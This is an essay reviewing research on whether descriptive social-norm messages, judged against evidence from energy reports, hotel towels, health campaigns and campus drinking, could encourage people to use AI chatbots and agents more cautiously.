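# Using descriptive social norms to shift public behavior toward AI safety

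## What a descriptive norm message is and which AI behaviors it could change

A descriptive norm message tells people what others do, in the hope that they will do the same. Examples include a hotel bathroom card reporting that 75% of guests reuse their towels, and the comparison with similar homes nearby that many electricity companies print in home energy reports. Such messages cost little and forbid nothing, which makes them attractive to governments, companies and campaigners. They might also encourage people to check a chatbot's answers, keep private data out of it, limit what an AI system may do unsupervised, or support rules for the AI industry. Few experiments have tried this directly. Most of the evidence comes from research on electricity, litter, health and computer security, so applying it to AI is an inference.

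### Kinds of norm

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separated two things that psychologists had long called "norms." A *descriptive norm* is what most people in a group do, or what people believe most of them do. An *injunctive norm* is what most people in a group approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to approve of what is common, but they can differ. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 American and British adults, 29.9% of users of chatbots such as ChatGPT said they regularly check the answers they get, while 89.5% said they were at least partly responsible for checking. The first figure describes a discouraging descriptive norm, and the second comes close to an injunctive norm in favor of checking. The figures are rough, since F-Secure sells security products and respondents reported their own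 habits, but the gap is too wide to be an accident of wording.

A *static norm* is a statement of how common a behavior is now. A *dynamic norm* is a statement that a behavior, or approval of it, is becoming more or less common. Stanford News (2017) printed both versions of a sign that researchers hung in laundry rooms during a California drought. The static sign told graduate students that most residents use full loads, while the dynamic sign told them that residents "are changing" and that most now use full loads. For AI, *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), has findings that could be used in either kind of message. About half of US adults use chatbots (static), and the share who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year (dynamic). Pew also reworded the question between the two years, which a one-line message would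 leave out.

The *reference group* is the set of people whose behavior the message reports. In the Pew survey, 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, against 28% of older adults, so "most people your age use ChatGPT" is true for a reader of 35 and false for that reader's parents. Senders must also choose whether to report the behavior of peers or authorities. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked British participants to imagine being a new analyst who sees either colleagues or a manager get help from an AI tool or from a senior analyst. The analyst then makes the same choice or the opposite one, and the client dislikes the result. Participants reported more regret when the analyst had chosen differently from the others. Whether the others were colleagues or the manager made no significant difference, though one imagined scenario cannot settle whether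 this holds in real offices.

A *perceived norm* is a person's own estimate of what others do or think. A chatbot user may believe that nearly everyone checks the answers, or that nobody does, and act on that belief without ever seeing F-Secure's figures. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2018) defines the descriptive norm itself as such a belief. A descriptive norm message tries to change this belief, so it can at most remind someone who already knows the true figure. Sometimes most members of a group misjudge what the others privately think or do, which is usually called pluralistic ignorance. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2024), a review across several disciplines, uses this term and notes that other fields write "empirical expectations" for descriptive norms and "normative expectations" for injunctive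 ones.

Not every common behavior is a social norm, however. Gelfand and colleagues point out that most people carry umbrellas in the rain and would do so even if nobody else did. Telling people how many others carry umbrellas would presumably persuade few of them to carry one. So before sending a message about AI, a campaign has to ask whether people's choices depend on what others do.

### Why other people's behavior might change one's own

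What other people do is evidence about what works. Cialdini and colleagues summarize the reasoning as "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." Copying saves the effort of working the question out, and it is most useful when a person is unsure, as many people are with a new AI product. But the evidence is only as good as the knowledge of the people being copied. Many chatbot users cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so the fact that a hundred million people rely on a chatbot is rather weak evidence of its accuracy. The habits of people who work with its errors every day, such as programmers or medical librarians, would be better evidence.

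People also infer that others approve of a behavior when they learn that it is common. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015), in *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, used the implicit association test, which measures how closely people associate two ideas by how fast they sort words, and found a strong association between "common" and "moral". Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, measured how each person's judgments changed, in six studies with 2,671 participants. People rated how much others approve of a behavior, read that 80% or 20% of people do it, and rated it again. Those who read 80% then judged the behavior more approved and more moral, and those who read 20% judged it less so, with the 80% figure having the larger effect. People changed their view of what is moral for others more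 readily than their view of what is moral for themselves.

Deutchman and colleagues also found larger shifts for fairness and conventions than for harm and personal preferences. If that carries over to AI, a message should have more effect on behaviors people see as etiquette or fair dealing, such as telling a colleague that a chatbot drafted a report, than on those they see as private tastes or plain wrongs. The studies measured online volunteers' beliefs and intentions but not their actions, so they support the idea that people approve more of behavior they think is common, but don't show whether they then act differently.

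Finally, other people's choices can change the consequences of one's own. Gelfand and colleagues describe models from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, in which a common behavior persists because people who depart from it fail to coordinate with everyone else or get punished. Competition works in a similar way. A freelance translator who checks every machine-made sentence is slower than rivals who check nothing. Learning that most rivals do check would reduce the translator's fear of losing clients by checking, and learning that they don't would increase it.

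When an action works only if enough people join, reporting how many have joined can encourage or discourage others. Suppose a boycott will change a company's behavior only if 100,000 customers join. Joining seems pointless when 500 people have signed up and worthwhile when 95,000 have. Once 300,000 have joined, a self-interested person can skip the boycott and still benefit from it, which economists call free riding. The signal that others approve of joining, however, should keep growing with the number. A sender who reports a large total to people tempted to free ride is relying on that approval to outweigh the temptation.

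### Focus theory

Cialdini and colleagues proposed that a norm directs behavior mainly when a person's attention is on it, and they called this the focus theory of normative conduct. In the first of five field experiments, 139 hospital visitors walked back to their cars through a parking garage that the researchers had either cleaned or covered in litter. Half of the visitors saw an actor drop a handbill on the floor, and the rest saw the actor walk past without littering. Every visitor then found a handbill under the windshield wiper, with no trash can in sight. When the actor had only walked past, 14% of visitors threw their handbill on the ground in the clean garage and 32% did in the littered one. When the actor had littered, the figures were 6% and 54%. The researchers thought the falling handbill made people look at the floor and notice what others had done there.

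Littering in the clean garage fell from 14% to 6% when the actor littered. It should have risen if people merely imitated the actor, or if they were reluctant only to spoil a spotless floor, since the actor had already spoiled it. The drop was too small to rule out chance, so the researchers tried again with 484 residents of a women's dormitory. There, 10.7% littered in a clean mailroom, compared with 3.6% when it held a single conspicuous piece of watermelon rind.

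Later work on this point has been mixed. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, published by Bergquist and colleagues in 2021. They again found less littering in clean places than in dirty ones, but their results for the single piece of litter ran contrary to the original. The finding that replicated is therefore one that rival explanations also predict. Dear-Ferguson (2025), in a dissertation that extended the replication, showed online participants videos of clean and littered sites. Litter made the norm more noticeable, but a sign against littering had no effect on what participants noticed or on the norms they perceived. In support of the theory, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, ran three experiments with 552 adults, who followed the norm against littering only when something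 had made them think about norms. It seems safe to plan on a norm having more influence on people who are thinking about it, but the evidence is too weak to claim that it influences only them.

A line about other users' caution probably does little on a help page and more on the screen where someone is about to paste in a medical record. Drawing attention to a norm also strengthens its influence, whether the norm is good or bad. Cialdini and colleagues therefore concluded that pointing to the descriptive norm helps only in places that are already fairly clean, and that in a dirty place a message should point to disapproval of littering. They tested the second conclusion with 259 library visitors. Of those whose handbill asked them not to litter, 10% littered it, compared with 25% of those whose handbill recommended an art museum. By F-Secure's numbers, checking chatbot answers is uncommon,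 so a message that reported the current rate could produce a boomerang effect, moving people away from the behavior it promotes.

### The behaviors at issue

Some careful habits, such as checking a chatbot's answer before acting on it and withholding sensitive data, mainly protect the person who has them. In F-Secure's survey, 16.7% of users said they had at some point typed sensitive data into a chatbot. A norm message can show that such care is normal, but it cannot remove practical obstacles. The most common reason users gave for not checking answers was that they had no reliable source to check against (37.5%).

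Other habits protect third parties. Passing on an AI answer without verifying it, which 20.8% of users admit to, exposes whoever receives it to possible errors. The stakes rise with AI agents, systems that act for the user by sending email, editing files or making purchases. Many agents offer an auto-approve setting, which lets the agent act without asking the user before each step. Leaving it off takes the user's time and causes interruptions, while much of the benefit goes to strangers, such as people whose inboxes or records the agent would otherwise have reached by mistake. Because users have less selfish reason to be careful here, social approval has to provide more of the motivation.

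Supporting regulation, signing a statement and keeping a pledge form a last group of behaviors, which achieve something only when many people join in. Messages about support can draw on opinion polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of US citizens opposed new data centers in their area and 21% favored them. Campaigns also use totals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organizes open letters about AI, shows a count of 134,015 beside its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on building AI far more capable than people. This total is not a share of any group, and it would be a tiny percentage of the public, even though it sounds large.

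People disagree about which of these behaviors count as safe, and researchers do not share a definition of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a conception that covers every harm from AI systems with one reserved for catastrophes, such as human extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues for the broader conception, partly because talking only about extinction puts off people who care about present-day failures. Under the narrower conception, lobbying for a treaty contributes to AI safety but double-checking a chatbot's recipe does not. Others see any use of AI as the hazard. *Principles for Refusing GenAI in education* (2025) is a pledge by teachers not to use generative AI to mark student work or design courses. QuitGPT, a campaign that Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) described as a political and ethical protest, asked people to cancel ChatGPT and move to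 rival chatbots, which changes who gets the money but perhaps not how carefully anyone uses AI. A message that praises "safe AI use" would therefore mean different things to different readers. Naming a specific act, such as reading an agent's plan before approving it, would make the intended behavior clear.

Adopting AI and using it cautiously are also separate targets, and promoting one can undermine the other. Much of the research on norms and AI, including that of Kornowicz and colleagues, treats reluctance to use AI as the problem, because AI advice can improve decisions. F-Secure found that 24.7% of people who use chatbots for many kinds of task check regularly, compared with 36.8% of people who use them for only a few. The survey doesn't show whether broad use makes people less cautious or less cautious people use AI for more tasks. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive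 System* (2026), a computer simulation, making unchecked use visible increased overreliance, whereas making checking strongly visible spread checking to nearly everyone. The simulated users copy one another by design, so the result illustrates how visible behavior could spread but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

Timing also matters if early habits with AI harden into norms that are difficult to undo, as *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) argues. The report, by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioral research to policy, called for building in reflective use and human oversight from the start. It put the decisive period at the 6 to 18 months after publication, most of which has now passed.

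### Three statistical terms

Studies of norm messages commonly report effects in *percentage points* or as *Cohen's d*. A change in percentage points is the difference between two percentages. If the share of users who check answers rises from 30% to 35%, it has risen by 5 percentage points, although the number of people checking has grown by about 17%. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If one group checks four answers a week on average and another checks five, with a standard deviation of five, d is 0.2, which researchers by convention call small. *Publication bias* is the tendency for studies that found an effect to be published more often than studies that did not, so an average over published studies tends to be too high.

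## How much change to expect from a norm message

The strongest evidence that norm messages can change behavior on a large scale comes from home energy reports, letters that the company Opower mailed to electricity customers on behalf of their utilities. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) used randomized trials with about 600,000 American households to estimate that the letters cut electricity use by 2.0% on average, about the same short-run effect as a price rise of 11% to 20%. Few other norm messages have done as well. When researchers pooled many studies on health and the environment and corrected for publication bias, the average effect was close to zero. Anyone planning a message about AI should therefore expect a small change, allow for none, and decide beforehand whether a small change would be worthwhile.

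### Home energy reports

The first page of each report compared the household's electricity use with that of 100 neighbors in similar houses. It also rated the household, and lighter users got a "Great" or "Good" with smiley faces. The rest of the report showed the household's own use and gave energy-saving tips that Opower matched to the recipient. For example, a family that had used a lot of electricity the previous summer was more likely to read about efficient air conditioners. The recipients were customers of twelve utilities and all lived in single-family homes, according to J-PAL, a research network that summarizes randomized trials.

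The 2% saving was the effect of the whole letter. Allcott (2009), in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, a working paper on the program's Minnesota trial, pointed out that every household on the mailing list got the comparison with neighbors, the feedback and the tips together. The trial could not separate their effects, although news reports had credited the comparison. Recipients could also save money, since electricity cost the average household about $1,000 a year. A one-line message about what other chatbot users do would offer no tips, personal feedback or bill to reduce, so it would probably change behavior less.

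In Minnesota, the letter program cost 5.25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it saved, which Allcott judged favorable compared with traditional efficiency programs. The heaviest users saved the most. Allcott calculated that a utility that could write to only half its customers would get twice the savings per dollar by choosing the households most likely to respond instead of choosing at random.

Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 households at the three longest-running sites to see whether the savings lasted. At one site, meters recorded electricity use every day. Within two weeks of the first report, households there had cut their daily use by about as much as turning off six 60-watt bulbs for an hour, but their use then rose again. Among households that got a report every three months, about half of the initial saving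 was gone within two months. This cycle of drop and rebound became weaker after the first four reports, as recipients grew used to the reports.

After about two years, the programs stopped sending letters to some households, chosen at random. Those households' energy savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. Households that kept getting letters saved 50% to 60% more in the third to fifth years than those whose letters had stopped, so recipients were still responding to the letters. Allcott and Rogers suggest that repeated letters gradually built habits or led people to buy more efficient equipment. If AI users respond similarly, a single notice in a chatbot would resemble the first energy report, with a quick effect that soon fades.

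The saving also looks smaller when converted to Cohen's d. Households at these sites used about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, with a standard deviation of about 15. A 2% saving is 0.6 kilowatt-hours, or a d of roughly 0.04, which is a fifth of the conventional value for a small effect. A study of a few hundred homes would not have detected the effect of even this program, the most successful norm program on record.

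### The hotel towels

Norm messages owe much of their reputation to a smaller experiment, a 2008 study by Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius of the bathroom cards that ask hotel guests to reuse towels. *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) recounts that in that study, 35.1% of guests who read a standard environmental appeal reused a towel, compared with 44.1% of those who read that almost 75% of guests did so. In a follow-up, 49.3% reused a towel when the card referred to guests who had stayed in the same room.

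Bohner and Schlüter repeated the experiment in two German hotels, and the norm message's advantage disappeared. In the first, with 724 observations, 81.9% of guests who read a norm message reused a towel, against 83.7% of those who read the standard appeal. In the second, with 204 observations, the figures were 76.5% and 93.3%. In one hotel, the message about guests in the same room did worse than the message about hotel guests in general, and in the other it did slightly better. Reading any card helped, since only 64.3% of guests in the second hotel reused towels before the cards arrived.

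German guests reused towels far more often than American ones from the start, so a reuse rate of 75% may not have impressed them. But when Bohner and Schlüter asked 64 local adults to guess the rate, the average guess was 46%, so 75% was probably higher than most guests expected.

Researchers then disagreed about how to combine the towel studies. In 2016 Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers pooled seven of them, most of which had found no significant effect on their own, and reported a Bayes factor of 36.89 in favor of norm messages. This means the data were about 37 times as likely if the messages worked as if they did not. Carlsson et al. (2017) called the conclusion wrong. Their summary in Replication Index's *Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (2016) explains that the calculation treated quite different studies as measurements of a single effect and allowed only for effects in the hoped-for direction.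 When they let the effect vary between studies, the same seven studies gave weak evidence at best.

### Pooled evidence on health, climate and giving

Three recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate, cover norm messages. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) pooled 89 randomized trials with 85,759 people in developed countries. The messages concerned diet, vaccination, cancer screening, drinking, doctors' prescribing and other health behaviors. One English campaign, for instance, told women by email or text message that 7 out of 10 women in their area had attended cervical screening the year before. On average the messages had a small effect (d = 0.14), but the estimate fell to 0.01 after correction for publication bias.

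The type of message, the way it reached people, the behavior, and the audience made no reliable difference. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also noted that only 10 of the 89 trials had asked participants beforehand what they believed others did. Many messages in the other trials may have had little chance of working because they told people something they already knew.

In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that tried to change environmental behavior without payments or rules. Social comparison, the category closest to norm messages, accounted for 32 estimates, with an average effect of 0.077 before correction and 0.008 after. The average for the 18 hotel towel estimates fell from 0.168 to 0.023.

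*Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (Chapman, Spence and colleagues, 2026) combined 113 samples with 100,469 people in 22 countries and found a correlation of 0.18 between norms and giving, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the relationship appeared only in published studies and in studies that were not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to an analysis plan in advance. Preregistration makes it harder to report only flattering results, so an effect that is absent from preregistered studies is suspect. The relationship was also weaker for descriptive norms than for injunctive ones, and weaker for norms people had just been shown than for norms they already held, so a descriptive norm message is on the weaker side of both comparisons.

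### How the correction works

The health and climate analyses both used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over many statistical models instead of relying on one. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the standard version, which has 36 models. In half of them the average effect is exactly zero, and in the other half it can take other values. Each half is split again into models where the true effect is the same in every study and models where it varies. Each of these four combinations is paired with nine options for publication bias, including no bias.

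Six of the accounts deal with selection by statistical significance, the conventional test of whether chance could easily have produced a result. If journals print every significant result but only one in four of the rest, each published nonsignificant study represents about four that were conducted, so the model gives it correspondingly more influence. The six accounts set the cutoffs at different points.

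The other two accounts compare small studies with large ones. A small study reaches significance only if it finds a large effect, so if journals favor significant results, published small studies will tend to show bigger effects than published large ones. The precision-effect test, or PET, fits a straight line relating each study's effect to its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and uses it to estimate the effect at a standard error of zero. Suppose three studies with standard errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 report effects of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.14. Their simple average is 0.27. The line through them drops by 0.13 at each step, so the corrected estimate is 0.01. A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error instead.

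The method then weights each model by how well it predicted the published results. The outcome is summarized with Bayes factors, which by convention are weak evidence between 1 and 3, moderate between 3 and 10, and strong above 10. Hardaker and colleagues obtained a factor of 63.5 in favor of a zero average across all 144 estimates. Because the method starts from even odds, the probability of a zero average becomes 63.5 / (63.5 + 1), or 98.4%. For social comparison alone, the factor was 7.21, which gives a probability of about 88%.

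Finally, the method takes a weighted average of the models' estimates. Models with no effect contribute zeros, so the 0.008 estimate for social comparison combines a high probability of no effect with a low probability of a larger one.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.11 for no effect, which would ordinarily mean the data are about nine times as likely if there is an effect. They interpret it as evidence against an effect, which fits their near-zero estimate, so the printed ratio is probably inverted.

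There are reasons to trust the method. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology*, write that it outperformed both selection models and the PET approach used alone, in simulations and on real data. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* reports that the evidence from experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, was overwhelming before correction and largely disappeared after it. The method can also leave substantial evidence of an effect. When Bartoš and colleagues, some of whom developed it, applied it to 199 meta-analyses in environmental science, the median probability of a real effect fell from 99.8% to 70.7%.

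### What could survive the correction

In Hardaker and colleagues' main analysis, almost all the weight went to models that used PET. These models treat larger effects in smaller studies as a sign of bias, but the pattern can have another cause. A researcher working with 60 households can visit each one, while a utility with 60,000 customers can only send letters, and the visits may work better. Hardaker and colleagues therefore reran the analysis with only selection models. The table gives each average effect as Cohen's d, with the Bayes factor in favor of zero in parentheses.

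| Type of intervention | Estimates | No correction | Full correction | Selection models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 0.093 | 0.000 (63.5) | 0.064 (0.776) |
| Social comparison | 32 | 0.077 | 0.008 (7.21) | 0.021 (4.01) |
| Hotel towels | 18 | 0.168 | 0.023 (4.12) | 0.047 (2.09) |

For the full set, the second analysis gave a factor of 0.776, which favors neither side. That is a serious objection to the claim that behavioral interventions in general do nothing, but it supports norm messages much less, because the evidence on social comparison still favored zero by four to one. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) cautions that selection models depend on idealized assumptions and recommends using them to explore a range of possibilities rather than to produce a single corrected figure.

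Some messages can also work even when the average effect is near zero. In the health trials, the true effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.17, even after correction. If these effects follow a bell curve around 0.01, roughly 30% of the messages had an effect above 0.1, and nearly half had an effect below zero. These shares are only a rough guide, because some of the variation must come from differences in what researchers measured and whom they studied. The variation in the climate studies was much smaller (0.04).

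Nobody has found a reliable way to predict which norm messages will work. *Unpacking dynamic norms* pooled 79 studies and found inconsistent effects even for messages about trends. The health trial with the second-largest effect (d = 0.99) was a statewide media campaign about alcohol that lasted 15 months, whereas many of the others sent a single message or letter. This campaign and the energy reports suggest that repetition matters, though two programs cannot prove it. Flecke, a researcher on the health review, said in the University of Innsbruck's *Health Campaigns* that the result does not mean norm messages never work, and that planners need to know beforehand what people believe the norm is.

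The energy reports' effect of about 0.04 standard deviations is well within the spread that Hardaker and colleagues found around zero. In their analysis, the studies with more than 500 observations per group, which covered all kinds of intervention, averaged 0.028 before correction and 0.021 after it, and the evidence very slightly favored a real effect. It is therefore reasonable to expect an effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation from a well-run, repeated message, and one nearer zero from a single line of text.

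### When a small effect justifies a message

Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's 10 million users check its answers, about the share in F-Secure's survey, and that a message raises the share by 0.5 percentage points. Then 50,000 more people check. In Cohen's d, that change is about 0.01, close to the corrected averages for health messages and social comparison. But this is an average, and the effect of a single message could be quite different. On Hardaker and colleagues' figures, the typical comparison message has about a seven in eight chance of doing nothing and a one in eight chance of raising the share by around 3 points, or 300,000 people.

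Whether a message that changes what 50,000 people do is worth sending depends first on how much time it takes from everyone who reads it. If each of the 10 million users spends five seconds reading, the total is about 14,000 hours, or 17 minutes for every person who changes. That is worthwhile if the message stops the person from acting on a wrong drug dose, but not if it only leads them to double-check a film recommendation. Some readers will also resent the message. Hahn (2016) surveyed experiments on energy use in *The Impact of Behavioral Science Experiments on Energy Policy* and concluded that some people want nudges and others do not. At Allcott and Rogers's three sites, about 2% of households asked for the letters to stop.

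A norm message should also work better than whatever else could be shown in its place. Guests in the German hotels responded at least as well to a plain appeal as to information about other guests. An AI company should likewise compare "most users in your field check dosages" with "check this dosage against the leaflet," as well as with no message. Where the company controls the relevant setting, changing the default will usually shift far more people than telling them what others choose. Messages are more useful where no setting exists, such as when someone decides whether to verify an AI-written summary before forwarding it.

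Small effects matter less in small groups. In a firm of 400 employees, an effect of 0.5 percentage points is two people, and a manager could probably persuade more than that in one meeting. Small effects also achieve little when a goal needs mass participation, as a boycott does. In the example above, 6.95 million users would still not be checking, so a company cannot rely on a message for protection when a single careless user can cause serious harm, for instance by letting an AI agent run unsupervised on a shared database.

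## Finding and correcting mistaken beliefs about what others do

Few of the health trials asked participants beforehand what they believed others did. Misperception correction starts with that question. A researcher measures how common a behavior is in a group and asks members how common they think it is. If the behavior is more common than they think, the researcher publishes the true figure.

Suppose 40% of a firm's staff check a chatbot's answers before sending them to clients. If staff guess on average that 20% do, publishing the real figure makes checking look more common than they had assumed. If they guess 60%, the real figure is discouraging, and the firm needs a different message. So the firm cannot tell whether publishing the figure will help until it knows what staff believe.

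### Campus drinking

The method grew out of research on student drinking. Prentice and Miller (1993), in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student felt. Students rated the average student as more comfortable than themselves. If their estimates had been accurate, the two ratings would have averaged about the same, so students were overestimating their peers' comfort with drinking. Over a semester, men's own attitudes moved toward this mistaken norm, but women's did not.

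Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what others think or do. The errors must lean in one direction, since scattered errors cancel out. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review, traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport. His student Daniel Katz found an early case among White fraternity members. Most told him privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but most also voted consistently to exclude them, because those in favor thought they were outnumbered.

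Such errors often arise because a group's most visible and vocal members are unlike the rest. At Vassar College in the 1970s, students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and faculty were also the most vocal. News and social media add to the problem by giving extra space to extreme views. Something similar could happen with AI at work. People can easily see a colleague using ChatGPT but are less likely to see anyone check its figures against the original report. They may therefore overestimate how common careless use is, though no survey seems to have tested this.

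In the 1990s, many colleges feared that their warnings about binge drinking were encouraging it, so they began to publicize statistics showing that most students drank moderately, according to The Hechinger Report, a news outlet that covers education. Some public health officials credited the change with a fall in heavy drinking. But drinking can fall for many reasons, and studies with comparison groups have been less encouraging.

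*Perception and Reality* (Wechsler et al., 2003) compared 37 American colleges that ran campaigns of this kind, aimed at students' beliefs about how much their peers drink, with 61 colleges that did not. Drinking at the campaign colleges did not fall on any measure and rose on some. Colleges with worse drinking problems may have been more likely to start a campaign, which would make the campaigns look less effective than they were. DeJong and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning colleges at random. In their first trial, with 18 colleges, students at the campaign colleges drank less than students at the others. When they repeated it with 14 more colleges in 2009, they found no effect and called the result a replication failure.

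Foxcroft and colleagues (2015) then reviewed 70 randomized trials with about 45,000 students for the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence. Most of these trials gave students personal feedback comparing their own drinking with the norm, by computer, by mail or face to face. The reviewers found some small reductions in drinking but judged them too small to matter in practice. It is not clear why correction did so little. One plausible reason is that students drink with friends, whose habits they already know, so a campus-wide average has little influence on how much they drink. An office worker who knows how the rest of the team uses AI might ignore a national figure for the same reason.

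### Surveys of AI use and attitudes

Several research groups have asked people about their own AI use and about other people's. When Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, about 60% said they used AI, while 90% said the average student did. The Hechinger Report compared this to drinking, since students who think everyone relies on AI may feel they must use it to keep up. Researchers have found a similar pressure among parents.

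At Middlebury, a small liberal arts college in Vermont, the share of students who said they used AI almost matched what their peers guessed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, report that students guessed on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 62.0% of the same 474 students said they used AI at least a few times a month. They also cite a Dartmouth College survey by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, in which the gap between guesses and reported use was small for asking AI to explain difficult concepts and very large for having it draft essays.

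| Group and behavior | Say they do it | Belief about others |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago students, any AI use | 60% | 90% |
| Middlebury students, regular AI use | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| Dartmouth students, explaining concepts | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| Dartmouth students, drafting essays | 17.0% | 63.4% |

The Middlebury figures also show the difference between pluralistic ignorance and the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others are like oneself. Groups of students who used AI more also gave higher estimates of how many of their peers used it, which is consistent with false consensus. But the average guess was close to the reported figure, so the student body as a whole was not mistaken. Individual guesses varied widely, and a poster with the campus average would have shown a higher figure than some students expected and a lower one than others expected.

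*Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research by Purcell and colleagues on tools that write messages or alter a person's voice or face on video. In 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools were in wide use, 765 American adults rated other people's likelihood of using such tools at 71.41 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their own at 40.44. The participants expected others to use AI more than they would themselves, but the researchers did not measure later use, so we don't know whether the participants were right.

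People seem to make the opposite mistake about attitudes. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how favorably others viewed AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it. Someone may make both mistakes at once, believing that everybody uses chatbots and that everybody slightly disapproves of using them.

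A campaign for AI safety has to be careful with that finding. Telling people that others like AI more than they think would correct a real mistake, but it would probably also increase AI use. The study recommends such messages as a way to promote acceptance of AI. To promote caution, a campaign needs a different figure, such as how many people check AI answers or refuse to give an agent their passwords, and it needs to know what people believe that figure to be.

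### Why a gap may not be a mistake

A survey can show a gap between what people think others do and what others report doing even when nobody is mistaken, most simply because the two questions measure different things. At Middlebury, the question about peers concerned "regular" use for schoolwork, while students reported their own use on a frequency scale for the semester, which could include use outside class. Contractor and Reyes had to decide which answers counted as regular, and they chose a few times a month or more. In their full sample, 82.7% of students had used AI at all that semester, and 36.9% used it at least a few times a week. The average guess about peers, 64.5%, was 18 points below the first figure and 28 points above the second. Their choice is reasonable, but the conclusion that students judge their peers accurately depends on it.

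The Chicago survey has a subtler problem, which is that its 90% may not mean students think 90% of their peers use AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Imas explained that the researchers asked students whether they used AI and then asked the same question about a representative friend. If exactly 60% of students used AI and everyone knew it, the typical student would be a user, so every respondent could truthfully answer yes about the typical student. The survey would show 100% against 60% although nobody was wrong. It is better to ask for a number, as the Middlebury survey did.

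But wording cannot easily explain all of the Chicago results. Students typically said that others used AI four or five days a week, while the most common answer about themselves was zero or one day. That leaves two explanations. Students may overestimate how much their peers use AI, in which case publishing the true figure would reassure them. Or they may be hiding their own use, in which case the 60% figure is too low and publishing it would mislead people.

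Ling, Kale and Imas favor hidden use as the explanation. They showed the two figures to a separate sample of 98 undergraduates and asked what could explain them. According to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, these students largely pointed to shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work. Imas told Chicago Booth Review that the true figure was probably close to 90%, but said nobody could be sure without data from students' computers. The students' answers are rather thin support, because they were guessing about other people, and their ability to do that accurately is in question. One student suggested the opposite, that a small group of heavy users makes everyone think AI use is universal.

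Other surveys give better reason to think the 60% is too low. The Middlebury survey, which ran the same winter as the Chicago one and also relied on students' own reports, found that 82.7% used AI. Contractor and Reyes cite 87.5% for Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Chicago students are unlikely to have been so different. A poster there saying "only 60% of students use AI" would probably have been false, and many students would have known it from looking around a lecture hall.

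People's answers about their own behavior depend a good deal on who might find out. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot study, more than a quarter of the students surveyed anonymously said they had cheated with AI-generated code, but only one of the 15 offered an interview about it accepted. A manager who asks staff by name whether they check AI output should not expect honest answers.

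People shade their answers toward what those around them approve of. Imas noted that workers whose employers push AI may exaggerate how much they use it, although students play it down. Checking a chatbot's answers is respectable nearly everywhere, so people probably overstate how much they do it. If 20% of users check, 30% claim to, and users guess that 20% of others do, a survey would suggest that people underestimate their peers by 10 points. A campaign would then publish the 30% figure and replace the public's correct belief with a flattering, false one.

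Averaging people's errors without regard to direction can also mislead. Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, asked 236 teachers and students at German universities how often they used AI for six academic tasks, such as translating and coding, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each group then guessed the other's answers. The paper reports that both groups "overestimated" the other by 1.02 points, but this figure ignores whether each guess was too high or too low. If the true average is 3, and half the respondents guess 2 while the other half guess 4, this method gives an average error of 1 point even though the group's average guess is exactly right.

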